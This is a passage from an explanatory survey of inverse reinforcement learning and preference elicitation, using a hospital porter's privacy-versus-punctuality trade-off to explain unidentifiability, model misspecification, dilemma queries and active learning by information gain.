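Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a driver wanted to merge between two slower cars. The observer had to determine which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the behavior removed only 0.3% of the observer's uncertainty. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged when speed mattered little but swerved off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot, so the difference in behavior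 removed about half of the uncertainty.

The porter's foresight has the same effect, since planning ahead prevents most conflicts between the norms. A robot would therefore learn more about which norm takes priority from a porter who never checks the examination schedule, even though a hospital would rather employ one who does.

These benefits depend on having the right model. When the simulated people had other biases and the observer assumed ordinary Boltzmann rationality, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward because they haven't noticed a larger one farther away. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equally large.

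The model didn't have to be perfect, though. An observer who knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of shortsightedness was better than ignoring shortsightedness. These results are encouraging, but the demonstrators were all simulated and each had exactly one bias, whereas a real porter could be shortsighted, optimistic and tired at the same time.

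### Why behavior alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

To avoid assuming the wrong bias, the robot might try to learn the porter's biases and priorities together from the recordings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns R into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. A planner and a reward function fit the person if applying the planner to the reward function produces the observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so missing data is not a problem.

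Even if the observer knows what the porter would do in every hospital, every reward function fits that behavior, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behavior anyway. For example, the porter might want to interrupt examinations but always fail to do so. Watching the porter in more hospitals wouldn't help, since the observer would learn nothing new. Whatever a robot does, its loss under some reward function that fits the behavior is at least half the largest possible loss.

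An obvious reply is that such explanations are absurdly contrived, and that a learner should prefer simple ones. Scientists do this all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of observations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the complexity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They find three useless explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be:

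- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the observed behavior regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner picks whatever is most rewarding right now.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks whatever is least rewarding right now.

A program for any of these needs only a description of the behavior and a few extra instructions. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function has to reproduce the behavior.

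Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner paired with a reward function fits the behavior, so does the reversed planner, which seeks the least reward, paired with the reversed reward function. The program for the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. Two goals that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want Bob's money and think that her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that his cards are better.

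In the last step of the argument, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with reasons but no proof, that the explanation most people would consider reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A reasonable explanation has to include precise facts about human biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why it shifts the price of chocolate more than that of wine. It also depends on judgments about what is rational, which differ between cultures and even within one person over time. Even without this step, the argument shows that behavior and simplicity don't single out the right explanation.

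The porter's robot starts with more knowledge than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer. It knows both norms and that breaking them is bad, so it can rule out a porter who loves interrupting examinations, but not one whose planner swaps the two weights. Suppose a porter behaves as if privacy weighed 3 and punctuality 1. Those may be the porter's weights, or the porter may give privacy 1 and punctuality 3 but always swap them when acting. The swap adds an instruction to the program, so a learner with a prior favoring simpler programs would tend to favor the porter without it. That preference would come entirely from the prior, and further observation would not strengthen it.

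### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People infer each other's preferences every day and often agree, so the problem can't be hopeless in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann think people manage this because they share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. A robot would need similar assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, propose some modest assumptions. The first is that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't sufficient, because it is also true of someone who consistently does the opposite of what they want. They therefore also assume either that the person acts close to optimally or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

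Assuming that the porter acts near-optimally works only if the robot applies the assumption to conflicts specifically. Suppose 2 of the month's 400 trips involve a conflict. A porter who swaps the two weights makes the wrong choice on those two trips but acts perfectly on the other 398, so the porter's behavior is still near-optimal, at 99.5%. To rule out the swap, the robot has to assume that the porter usually makes the right choice when the norms conflict. This assumption is reasonable, but the recordings can't confirm it.

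Knowing what the porter wants in some tasks is more useful, because it can reveal how attentive the porter is to each norm. Suppose the hospital runs a training exercise in which the porter loses one point for each entry and one for each late medicine, and cares only about the points. In the exercise, the porter makes a needless entry 27% of the time and a needless late delivery 5% of the time. Since both mistakes cost one point, β must be 0.99 for privacy and 2.94 for punctuality. Dividing the results from the ward by these numbers gives

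p = 1.99 / 0.99 ≈ 2.0

q = 3.89 / 2.94 ≈ 1.3.

Privacy now weighs about 1.5 times as much as punctuality, which reverses the ranking. This result assumes that the porter plans in the same way in both settings, and so is as attentive in the exercise as on the ward. But people tend to look at curtains more carefully when they know they are being scored.

Shah and colleagues tested their assumptions on simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares held rewards or penalties. There were 12 kinds of people: one who planned optimally, five with biases such as shortsightedness or overconfidence, and a noisier version of each. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned and used it to infer the rewards. They then measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

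| What the learner assumed about the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network was an imprecise planner, which lowered the results more than learning the biases raised them. When the person was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planner raised the result from about 87% to 98.1%. With a noisy version of the same person, the exact planner reached only 8.7%, so exact planning helps little if the model of the person is wrong.

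The last row of the table supports Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The learner without a starting point inferred almost worthless rewards, but it predicted people's actions best. For the optimal person, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly in new grids with the same rewards and different walls, compared with 63.6% for the learner that started from an optimal planner. An engineer who chose between these learners by how well they predicted behavior would have picked the one that failed to infer useful rewards.

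The method also needs far more data than a hospital could provide. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations in each experiment, and the learner with known rewards received the rewards for 7,000 of them.

### Modeling habits

The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as independent, but a porter who misreads a curtain today will probably misread it tomorrow. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, adapt the formula to such habits. Their example is a person who can walk to work by several routes and takes a longer one four days in a row. If the observer knows the person wants a short walk, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because it treats the first four days as unrelated mistakes.

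Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to whole policies instead of individual actions. A policy's probability is proportional to exp(βJ), where J is its expected total reward. In effect, the person picks a way of doing things once, usually a fairly good one, and sticks to it. After seeing a few actions, the observer updates the policies' probabilities and predicts that the person will take the longer route again.

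They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The new model adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. It predicted almost as well as a model trained to imitate people from many recordings of others playing in the same kitchen.

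The players' goal was known, since everyone wanted to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning but leave that to future work. Their results still suggest a problem for a robot that relies on the ordinary formula, because if the formula can't explain what people do when their goal is known, it is unlikely to find the right goal from what they do.

If the porter's robot had a model of habits, it would treat a hundred entries as the result of one choice. Like the calculation for a fixed misreading in the last section, this would prevent false confidence, but the robot still couldn't tell whether the porter's habit reflects a priority or a misunderstanding.

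### How wrong a model can be

No model of the demonstrator is exactly right, so it would help to know how much error the robot can tolerate. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out when a learner that has unlimited data and assumes one model will still infer a good enough reward function from someone who follows another.

Perfect rationality is the most fragile assumption, because any departure from it can mislead the learner. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality instead will still identify the best behavior as long as the person chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other, even if the person's mistakes otherwise follow almost any pattern.

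But the learner is guaranteed to rank all the other behaviors correctly only if its only error is the value of β and β is the same in every situation. A porter who is less attentive to curtains than to clocks doesn't meet this condition. The porter keeps each norm most of the time, so the robot correctly infers that it should keep both whenever it can. It may still be wrong about which violation is worse, which matters when it can't keep both.

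In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the size of the error on a scale from 0, for two reward functions that rank all policies the same way, to 1. They prove that for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with the rewards, including the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed behavior can produce an error of almost any size. A slight mistake about the discount factor or the effects of actions can produce an error of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

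When a porter is very careful, a tiny change in behavior can reverse the inferred ranking of norms. Suppose the porter makes a needless entry once in 10,000 opportunities and a needless late delivery once in 1,000. Under the Boltzmann formula, privacy is then 1.33 times as important as punctuality. Swapping the two rates would make punctuality 1.33 times as important as privacy. The swap changes each rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so a camera that misread one trip in a thousand could reverse the ranking.

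These are worst cases, and the proofs allow for every possible reward function. A robot that considers only two weights can go wrong in fewer ways. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the failures, as long as the true reward is among those that remain. The porter's true reward might not be among them. If the porter waits outside partly to avoid a bad-tempered doctor, no pair of weights on privacy and punctuality is correct.

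A wrong model does less harm when the robot only has to behave well in the surroundings where it learned. Kasenberg and colleagues tested a norm-learning program on simulated agents that had no norms. The agents moved around a grid of 16 squares with random rewards and tried only to collect as much reward as possible. The program searched for short formulas in temporal logic that the agent's behavior violated much less than random movement would.

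In many of the 50 trials, a second agent that followed the inferred norms collected almost as much reward as the first. The norms were fictional but useful for acting in that grid. The trials hardly tested priorities, and the researchers left it to future work to find out which norms matter most and how to handle conflicts between them. In the porter's case, the same search could easily produce the rules "never enter during an examination" and "always deliver on time". Both would fit a month of conflict-free trips very well, but they would not settle what the robot should do when a delivery is due during an examination.

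## Dilemma queries

The porter's robot can use a dilemma query, a question or staged situation in which every answer sacrifices one norm to another, instead of waiting for privacy and punctuality to conflict by chance. If the porter is rational, each answer bounds the ratio between the privacy weight p and the punctuality weight q, which a month of ordinary trips may never do.

A dilemma query can be staged or described. In a staged dilemma, the hospital arranges a conflict, such as a delivery that falls due during an examination, and the robot watches what the porter does. In a described dilemma, the robot asks the porter which of two outcomes is worse, for example entering once during an examination or delivering two medicines late.

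Describing a dilemma in words removes much of the ambiguity that made observed violations hard to interpret. The porter can't misread a closed curtain if the question states that a doctor is behind it, and can't avoid the conflict by changing the order of the round. In a staged dilemma, the porter can still do either, and if the patients are real, one of them gets medicine late or has an examination interrupted. But staging lets the robot see what the porter does, which may differ from what the porter would say.

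### What staged situations can identify

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh study a learner that places the same agent in one environment after another and observes its optimal behavior in each. An environment consists of the possible states, the available actions and where each action leads, but not the rewards.

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from how we write down rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behavior in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but it doesn't affect what the agent does. Experimental ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few situations, and observing it in better-chosen ones can remove it.

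In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, but less. If the agent goes to y in a maze where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it also values y. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a fifth, as in their simulations, y must be worth at least 21% as much as x for the agent to choose it.

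The main theorem is about an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. Let d be the number of states, and let ε (epsilon) be the largest error the experimenter will accept in any state's reward, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter finds the best and worst states. In each state, the agent can stay or move to a partner state, and an agent that stays shows that its state is at least as good as the partner. Each environment halves the number of candidates, so about log₂ d environments find the best state, and as many again find the worst.
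2. The experimenter measures the other states. In each one, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Staying shows that the state's reward is at least 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α to halve the remaining range each time, so about log₂(1/ε) environments are enough.

The total number of environments grows as log(d/ε). With 1,024 states and an ε of 0.01, it is at most 10 + 10 + 7 = 27. So few are needed because each environment tests every state at once, and the experimenter sees what the agent would do in each state. Putting the same choices to a person one at a time would take about 9,200 questions.

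Two norms require far fewer queries. Suppose a porter must choose between delivering one medicine late and opening a door that has probability α of having an examination behind it. If p is the weight on privacy and q is the weight on punctuality, the two options are equally bad when αp = q. A porter with p = 5 and q = 1 delivers the medicine late when α is 0.5 or 0.25, and opens the door when α is 0.125 or 0.1875. These four choices show that p/q is between 4 and 5.33.

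The procedure relies on the continuity axiom, so it can't measure a strict order. A porter who always puts privacy first would refuse every gamble.

Real experimenters have less control. In a simulation, Amin and Singh let the learner change only the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. From a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than 5 on its worst square. This error fell to 0.97 after 25 random mazes and to 0.27 after 25 mazes that the learner chose based on earlier results.

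Randomly varying the surroundings therefore achieved most of the improvement. But an error of 0.97 is almost the entire value of a minor square, so a learner that relied on random mazes could still overlook one.

### Changing incentives and comparing wards

An experimenter can also change the incentives without changing the surroundings. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide a person's reward into an unknown part that is the same in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part specific to the task, such as parking the car. The experimenter raises or lowers the known part until the person's choice changes, which reveals the size of the unknown part. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the unknown part to within an error of ε grows only as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

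The hospital could do this by lengthening each of the porter's detours until the porter refuses to take it. If the porter refuses at 500 meters when the detour avoids entering a room during an examination, and at 100 meters when it keeps a medicine on time, then entering is 5 times as bad as delivering the medicine late. The robot then doesn't have to wait for a refusal to happen on its own.

If the learner can't choose its tasks, Amin and colleagues can guarantee only a limit on the number of serious mistakes it makes, provided a person shows it the right behavior after each one. For two weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula gives a maximum of 48 serious mistakes. The learner may never find the weights, because its tasks may never test them. A robot on quiet wards could work for years without a mistake and then make its first one when the norms conflict.

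Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing a Boltzmann-rational person in two environments can be enough to identify their reward function. In one environment, an observer can't separate the value of an action in itself from the value of its consequences. The porter may wait outside an examination because interrupting is bad, or because an angry doctor would hold up the next delivery. These explanations predict different behavior on another ward where doctors never hold anyone up.

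Each environment leaves one unknown per state, the value of being in that state. Comparing the person's behavior in the two environments gives one equation for every action in every state. If actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments, these equations determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect behavior.

This method requires fewer environments than Amin and Singh's procedure because it also uses how often the porter makes mistakes. The robot would therefore have to know how reliably the porter chooses on both wards. If the two wards are nearly alike, small errors in the observed frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

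### How to write a good question

A dilemma query must not include an option that is better on every norm, because choosing that option reveals nothing about the ratio. For example, the robot shouldn't ask whether it is worse to interrupt one examination or to interrupt two and also deliver a medicine late, except to check that the porter is paying attention.

The options should differ only in the norms in question. If going in also saves the porter a long walk, the answer partly reflects how much the porter dislikes walking. Details that change from one question to the next can also affect the answers. A porter can consistently choose to wait with a vitamin tablet and go in with insulin, but the robot will treat the answers as contradictory if it counts both simply as late medicines.

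The questions have to vary the numbers of entries and late medicines. If they always compare one entry with one late medicine, they can't distinguish a moderately heavy privacy weight from a strict order that puts privacy first. The ratio between the numbers has to vary too, because one entry against two late medicines tests the same ratio as two against four.

The case also has to be believable. A porter who could normally leave the medicines with a nurse will wonder why that isn't possible now, and one who carries at most 20 medicines in a shift won't take a question about 1,000 seriously. This limits how far the quantities can vary. A broken elevator makes 40 late medicines plausible. To go beyond that, the robot can ask about a small chance of an entry, although people may find small probabilities hard to judge.

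Here is a bad query:

> A doctor is examining a frightened old woman. Do you barge in with her pills, or let them be a little late?

The word "barge" suggests which answer the designer wants. The woman's fear is a reason to wait that has nothing to do with privacy. "A little late" may not count as late at all, and the porter doesn't know how many pills there are or what they are for. A better version would be:

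> A doctor is examining a patient in a six-bed room and needs another ten minutes. You are at the door with one routine medicine for each of three other patients in the room, all due in two minutes. Nobody else can take them in. Is it worse to go in now or to deliver all three late?

The robot can repeat the question with one medicine or five, keeping everything else the same. If the porter thinks that going in is worse than three late medicines but better than five, the ratio lies between 3 and 5.

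### Learning a principle from ethicists' answers

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that derives ethical principles from ethicists' answers to described dilemmas. In one set of dilemmas, a car can either take control from its driver or leave the driver in control. An ethicist rates both options on duties such as staying in the lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, and decides which is right. The program uses only the differences between the ratings. When a driver keeps drifting out of the lane, taking control scores 2 points higher on staying in the lane and 2 points lower on autonomy, and the ethicist prefers taking control.

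The program starts with a principle that counts any action as preferable to any other. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle no longer favors any option the ethicist rejected. If the principle now fails to favor an option the ethicist preferred, the program adds another set of minimums to cover it.

From six driving dilemmas, the program derived a principle with five such sets. For example, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better at staying in the lane, or at least 1 point better at preventing imminent harm to people. If the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane, swerving is better at preventing harm and driving on is better at staying in the lane, so the principle ranks each option above the other.

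None of the six dilemmas set staying in the lane against preventing harm, so the program had no evidence about which duty takes priority. Fixed weights would have the same problem. A weighted sum reproduces all six judgments with weights of 1 for autonomy, speed limits and avoiding collisions, 2 for staying in the lane and 3 for preventing harm. It still does if the 2 and the 3 are swapped. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle.

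GenEth makes good use of contradictions. If the ethicist judges two dilemmas with identical ratings differently, either the ratings are too coarse or a relevant duty is missing, and the ethicist has to identify the difference. Similarly, if the porter says on Monday that going in is worse than one late medicine, but says on Tuesday that it is better, the robot could ask what changed and learn that Tuesday's medicine was insulin.

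Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth on 28 questions from four areas, including medication reminders. Five ethicists gave 140 answers, 88% of which matched the program's. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time, while the other four agreed with it 85% of the time. The program had also learned from 60% of the questions. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers later connected GenEth to a simulated Nao robot, which used it to choose among six actions, such as charging itself or reminding a patient to take medication.

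*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) criticizes relying on ethicists, because morally irrelevant details can influence people's intuitions and ethicists' intuitions don't differ much from ordinary people's. The Andersons explain in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) that they use examples in which the correct action is clear. This probably makes the answers more reliable, but it also makes them less informative. If everyone agrees that the porter should wait when one medicine is at stake and go in when 20 are, the ratio could be anywhere between 1 and 20.

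### Estimating weights from paired profiles

A designer can let many features vary at random and separate their effects afterward, instead of keeping everything else constant. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, the profiles listed years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and level of obesity.

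Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, describe a typical pair of patients. Both would gain 25 years of life. Patient A has three elderly dependents and has waited five years. Patient B has no dependents and has waited one year, but would work 30 hours a week instead of 10.

Each participant judged 60 pairs per session, most with random values. The researchers shuffled the order of the features so no feature was always at the top. To check attention, two pairs per session included a patient who would supposedly lose years of life from the transplant.

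The researchers then estimated a weight β for each feature from the participant's choices, using the formula

log(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁ × (A₁ − B₁) + β₂ × (A₂ − B₂) + …,

where P(A) is the probability of choosing patient A, and A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature. The ratio of two weights shows, for example, how many years of life make up for one dependent.

Random pairs often contain no trade-off. The smaller study used four features with three levels each. If all levels are equally likely, one patient is at least as good as the other on every feature in 38% of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues also wrote some pairs deliberately. In one, patient A would gain 20 years to B's 10 and was no worse on any other feature; 99.7% of answers favored A. In another, A would gain more years and had more dependents, but B had waited longer and would work more; only 63% favored A.

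Sixty questions are not many for five features. The researchers simulated participants who always followed the same strict order, with waiting time first. Models trained on different sessions with the same simulated participant agreed on only about 89% of all possible pairs.

### Generating dilemmas in bulk

Language models can write far more dilemmas than people can. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used model-written dilemmas to compare the priorities of other language models. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a request that a chatbot could answer only by trading one value off against the other. In one example, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will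 definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

The researchers also had models rewrite the requests so that the user leaned toward one value or the other, which brought the total to more than 410,000. Twelve leading models of the time answered them, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The researchers selected requests whose answers received very different scores and removed near-duplicates, which left 43,960. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini tended to prioritize emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok tended to prioritize efficiency.

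The requests also exposed conflicts among the rules OpenAI publishes for its models. Where five OpenAI models disagreed most, evaluators found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the models disagreed least. In some of these cases, refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions and helping broke a safety rule, so hardly any answer could follow both.

These requests constrain the answer less than the porter's questions do, because a chatbot can write an answer that serves both values or neither. In an Alignment Forum post that reuses the data, a researcher named Tim gives an example meant to set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". A user who claims to be helping the police asks how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined because such work requires legal authority. The answer scored 2 for legal justice and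 0 for experience sharing, so it provides little evidence of which value the model prioritizes.

Like Buyl and colleagues' scores, the results don't reflect how much is at stake, so they can produce a ranking but not weights. Tim estimated a ranking for each model and used it to predict which value would prevail in new requests. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok 4 but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing. o4-mini may have weak priorities, or its choices may depend on the stakes, which a ranking doesn't reflect.

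### What designed cases leave out

Designers can only write dilemmas about norms they have thought of. Suppose the porter also follows a hygiene norm against entering rooms while a doctor is treating an open wound. If the robot asks only about privacy and punctuality, the porter may picture such a room and answer that going in is much worse than being late. The robot would then overestimate the privacy weight. Keswani and colleagues describe the general problem as misspecification, where people use features or rules that the learner's model doesn't include. More questions of the same kind won't solve it, but the robot could ask the porter to explain some of the answers.

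The method of generating cases can also exclude some where a wrong priority could do a great deal of harm. Zhang and colleagues note that safety measures blocked many attempts to generate high-risk requests, so their data contain too few cases involving real biological and chemical dangers.

A forced choice also hides the possibility that neither norm takes priority. A porter who considers the conflict a genuine moral dilemma still has to pick an option, and the robot will interpret the answer as a priority. The robot could let the porter answer "neither is worse" or "I would do something else", but a porter who finds the question unpleasant may choose one of these answers to avoid deciding.

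The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of norms. If a hospital has 21 norms, asking about five quantities for each pair would take 1,050 questions. Few porters would answer them all, so the robot has to choose which ones to ask.

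## Choosing the next dilemma by active learning

The robot needs far fewer than 1,050 questions if it uses earlier answers to choose each new one. With five quantities to try for a pair of norms, it can ask about the middle one first and then skip either the larger or the smaller ones, depending on the answer, so three questions are enough. If the porter has a fixed weight for each norm, the robot also doesn't have to ask about all 210 pairs. It can compare 20 of the norms with the remaining one, which takes 60 questions, and calculate the other ratios from the results, though less precisely.

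Researchers call this active learning. The robot repeats four steps:

1. It keeps a posterior over the possible weights, based on the recordings and the answers so far.
2. It predicts how much it would learn from each question it could ask, and picks the best one.
3. It puts that question to the porter.
4. It updates the posterior with Bayes' theorem and returns to step 2.

The robot plans only one question ahead, because finding the best sequence of questions usually takes too much computation. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) offered a proof that this shortcut performs nearly as well as the best sequence. But *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states that there is no such guarantee, because the mathematical property behind it doesn't extend to questions that depend on earlier answers. The evidence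 for planning one question ahead is therefore mainly experimental.

### Halving the interval

The two trade-offs in the recordings showed that an entry is between 1 and 3 times as bad as a late medicine. Suppose the robot considers every ratio in this range equally likely and the porter answers without mistakes. The best question tests the middle of the range by asking whether it is worse to enter once or to deliver two medicines late. If the porter would wait, the ratio is between 2 and 3. The robot then asks about two entries against five late medicines, which tests a ratio of 2.5. If the porter would still wait, the ratio is between 2.5 and 3.

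Information theory measures this progress in bits. A question with two equally likely answers yields 1 bit, which here means that the answer cuts the interval in half. A question whose answer the robot can predict with 90% confidence yields only 0.47 bits on average. For example, five entries against six late medicines tests a ratio of 1.2, and 90% of the range from 1 to 3 lies above that. The robot therefore expects that the porter would wait, and that answer hardly shrinks the interval. There is only a one in ten chance that the porter would go in, which would shrink the interval to between 1 and 1.2.

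The porter's mistakes further reduce what the robot learns. If the porter gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, even the question about two late medicines yields only 0.28 bits. The robot would need at least four such answers to learn as much as from one reliable answer.

Halving the interval also requires increasingly large numbers. After 2.5, the robot would have to ask about four entries against 11 late medicines, and then about eight entries against 21 or 23. A porter would find these questions absurd, and the answers might not be useful. If the robot will only have to choose between one entry and some number of late medicines, the first answer already settles every decision. A porter who would wait with two medicines at stake has a ratio between 2 and 3, so the robot should wait for one or two medicines and go in for three or more. The second question would still yield a full bit,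 because bits measure what the robot learns about the weights, whether or not that changes what it does.

A learner can instead choose the questions that most improve its final decision. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) tested a method of this kind on 193 online workers, who compared policies for giving scarce critical care beds to COVID-19 patients. The method keeps all the weights that fit a person's answers so far, allowing for some inconsistency. It then picks the question whose answer will let it recommend the policy with the best worst case over the remaining weights.

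Each participant answered one set of questions chosen by this method and another chosen at random. The method recommended a policy from each set of answers, and participants said which policy they preferred. The chosen questions were 21% better than the random ones at producing policies that participants preferred. This is useful evidence because the answers came from real people, while most tests of active learning use simulated answers.

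### Two ways to score a question

To predict how much it will learn from a question, the robot needs a model of how the porter answers. The usual choice is the Boltzmann formula, applied to the two options in the question. It gives P(a | w), the probability that a porter with weights w chooses option a over option b. Averaging P(a | w) over the posterior gives P(a), the probability the robot assigns to that answer before asking.

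Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, choose questions by volume removal. Each answer lowers the probability of the weights that made it unlikely. If the porter chooses a, the update removes a share 1 − P(a) of the total probability before rescaling. The porter does so with probability P(a), and the same reasoning applies to b, so the expected removal is

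P(a) × (1 − P(a)) + P(b) × (1 − P(b)) = 1 − P(a)² − P(b)².

This is largest, at 0.5, when the robot assigns both answers the same probability. In a driving simulation, the method learned how people wanted a car to drive faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively.

Bıyık and colleagues discovered a serious flaw in volume removal. If the robot asks someone to compare an option with itself, both answers are equally likely, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. The method had worked in practice because search programs usually failed to find this question and returned a more useful one. But they still often produced questions that were nearly as bad, such as whether a robot arm should move at 4.9 or 5.1 meters per second.

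Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w).

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two possible answers, it is −P(a) log₂ P(a) − P(b) log₂ P(b). The first entropy term is the robot's uncertainty about what the porter will say. The second is the porter's own uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the answer would be to someone who knew the porter's weights, averaged over the posterior. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the porter can give with confidence.

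The table applies both scores to the porter, with the ratio still between 1 and 3.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Porter's uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One entry or two late medicines, reliable answer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Five entries or six late medicines, reliable answer | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.18 |
| One entry or two late medicines, wrong answer 20% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.50 |
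| One late medicine in room 4 or one in room 5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.50 |

Volume removal gives three of these questions the same score, including one that reveals nothing about the ratio.

Information gain is also higher when the stakes are larger. Suppose a late medicine has weight 1, an entry has a weight between 1 and 3, and β is 1. Asking about one entry against two late medicines yields only 0.06 bits, because the two options differ so little that the porter is almost guessing. Asking about five entries against ten late medicines tests the same ratio but yields 0.54 bits. This advantage comes entirely from the Boltzmann formula, which implies that people answer more reliably when the options' total weights differ more. A real porter might find the second question as hard as the first, or harder. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by how well it models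 the person.

They compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets, and learning was faster with information gain on all of them. They then tested both methods on people, 15 in simulations of driving and tossing and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behavior that the robot had learned from those questions.

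Part of this success is due to how hard the volume removal questions were. In the simulated tasks, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. Even so, *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as the standard way to choose questions about preferences.

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty from each question's expected gain, for example for the porter's time, and stops when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. If the hospital sets the penalty at 0.3 bits, the robot will ask a reliable porter about one entry against two late medicines, but not a porter who gets such questions wrong 20% of the time.

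### Demonstrations first, then questions

In Bıyık and colleagues' method, the robot computes a posterior from demonstrations, then refines it by asking questions. They prove that asking questions after the demonstrations is at least as informative as asking them first, because the robot can adapt its questions to what it has already seen. A demonstration can also reveal much more than a comparison question, which yields at most 1 bit of information.

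In three simulated tasks, a robot that saw one demonstration and asked 10 questions learned as much as a robot that saw no demonstrations and asked 20 to 35 questions. But on a task with a robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one.

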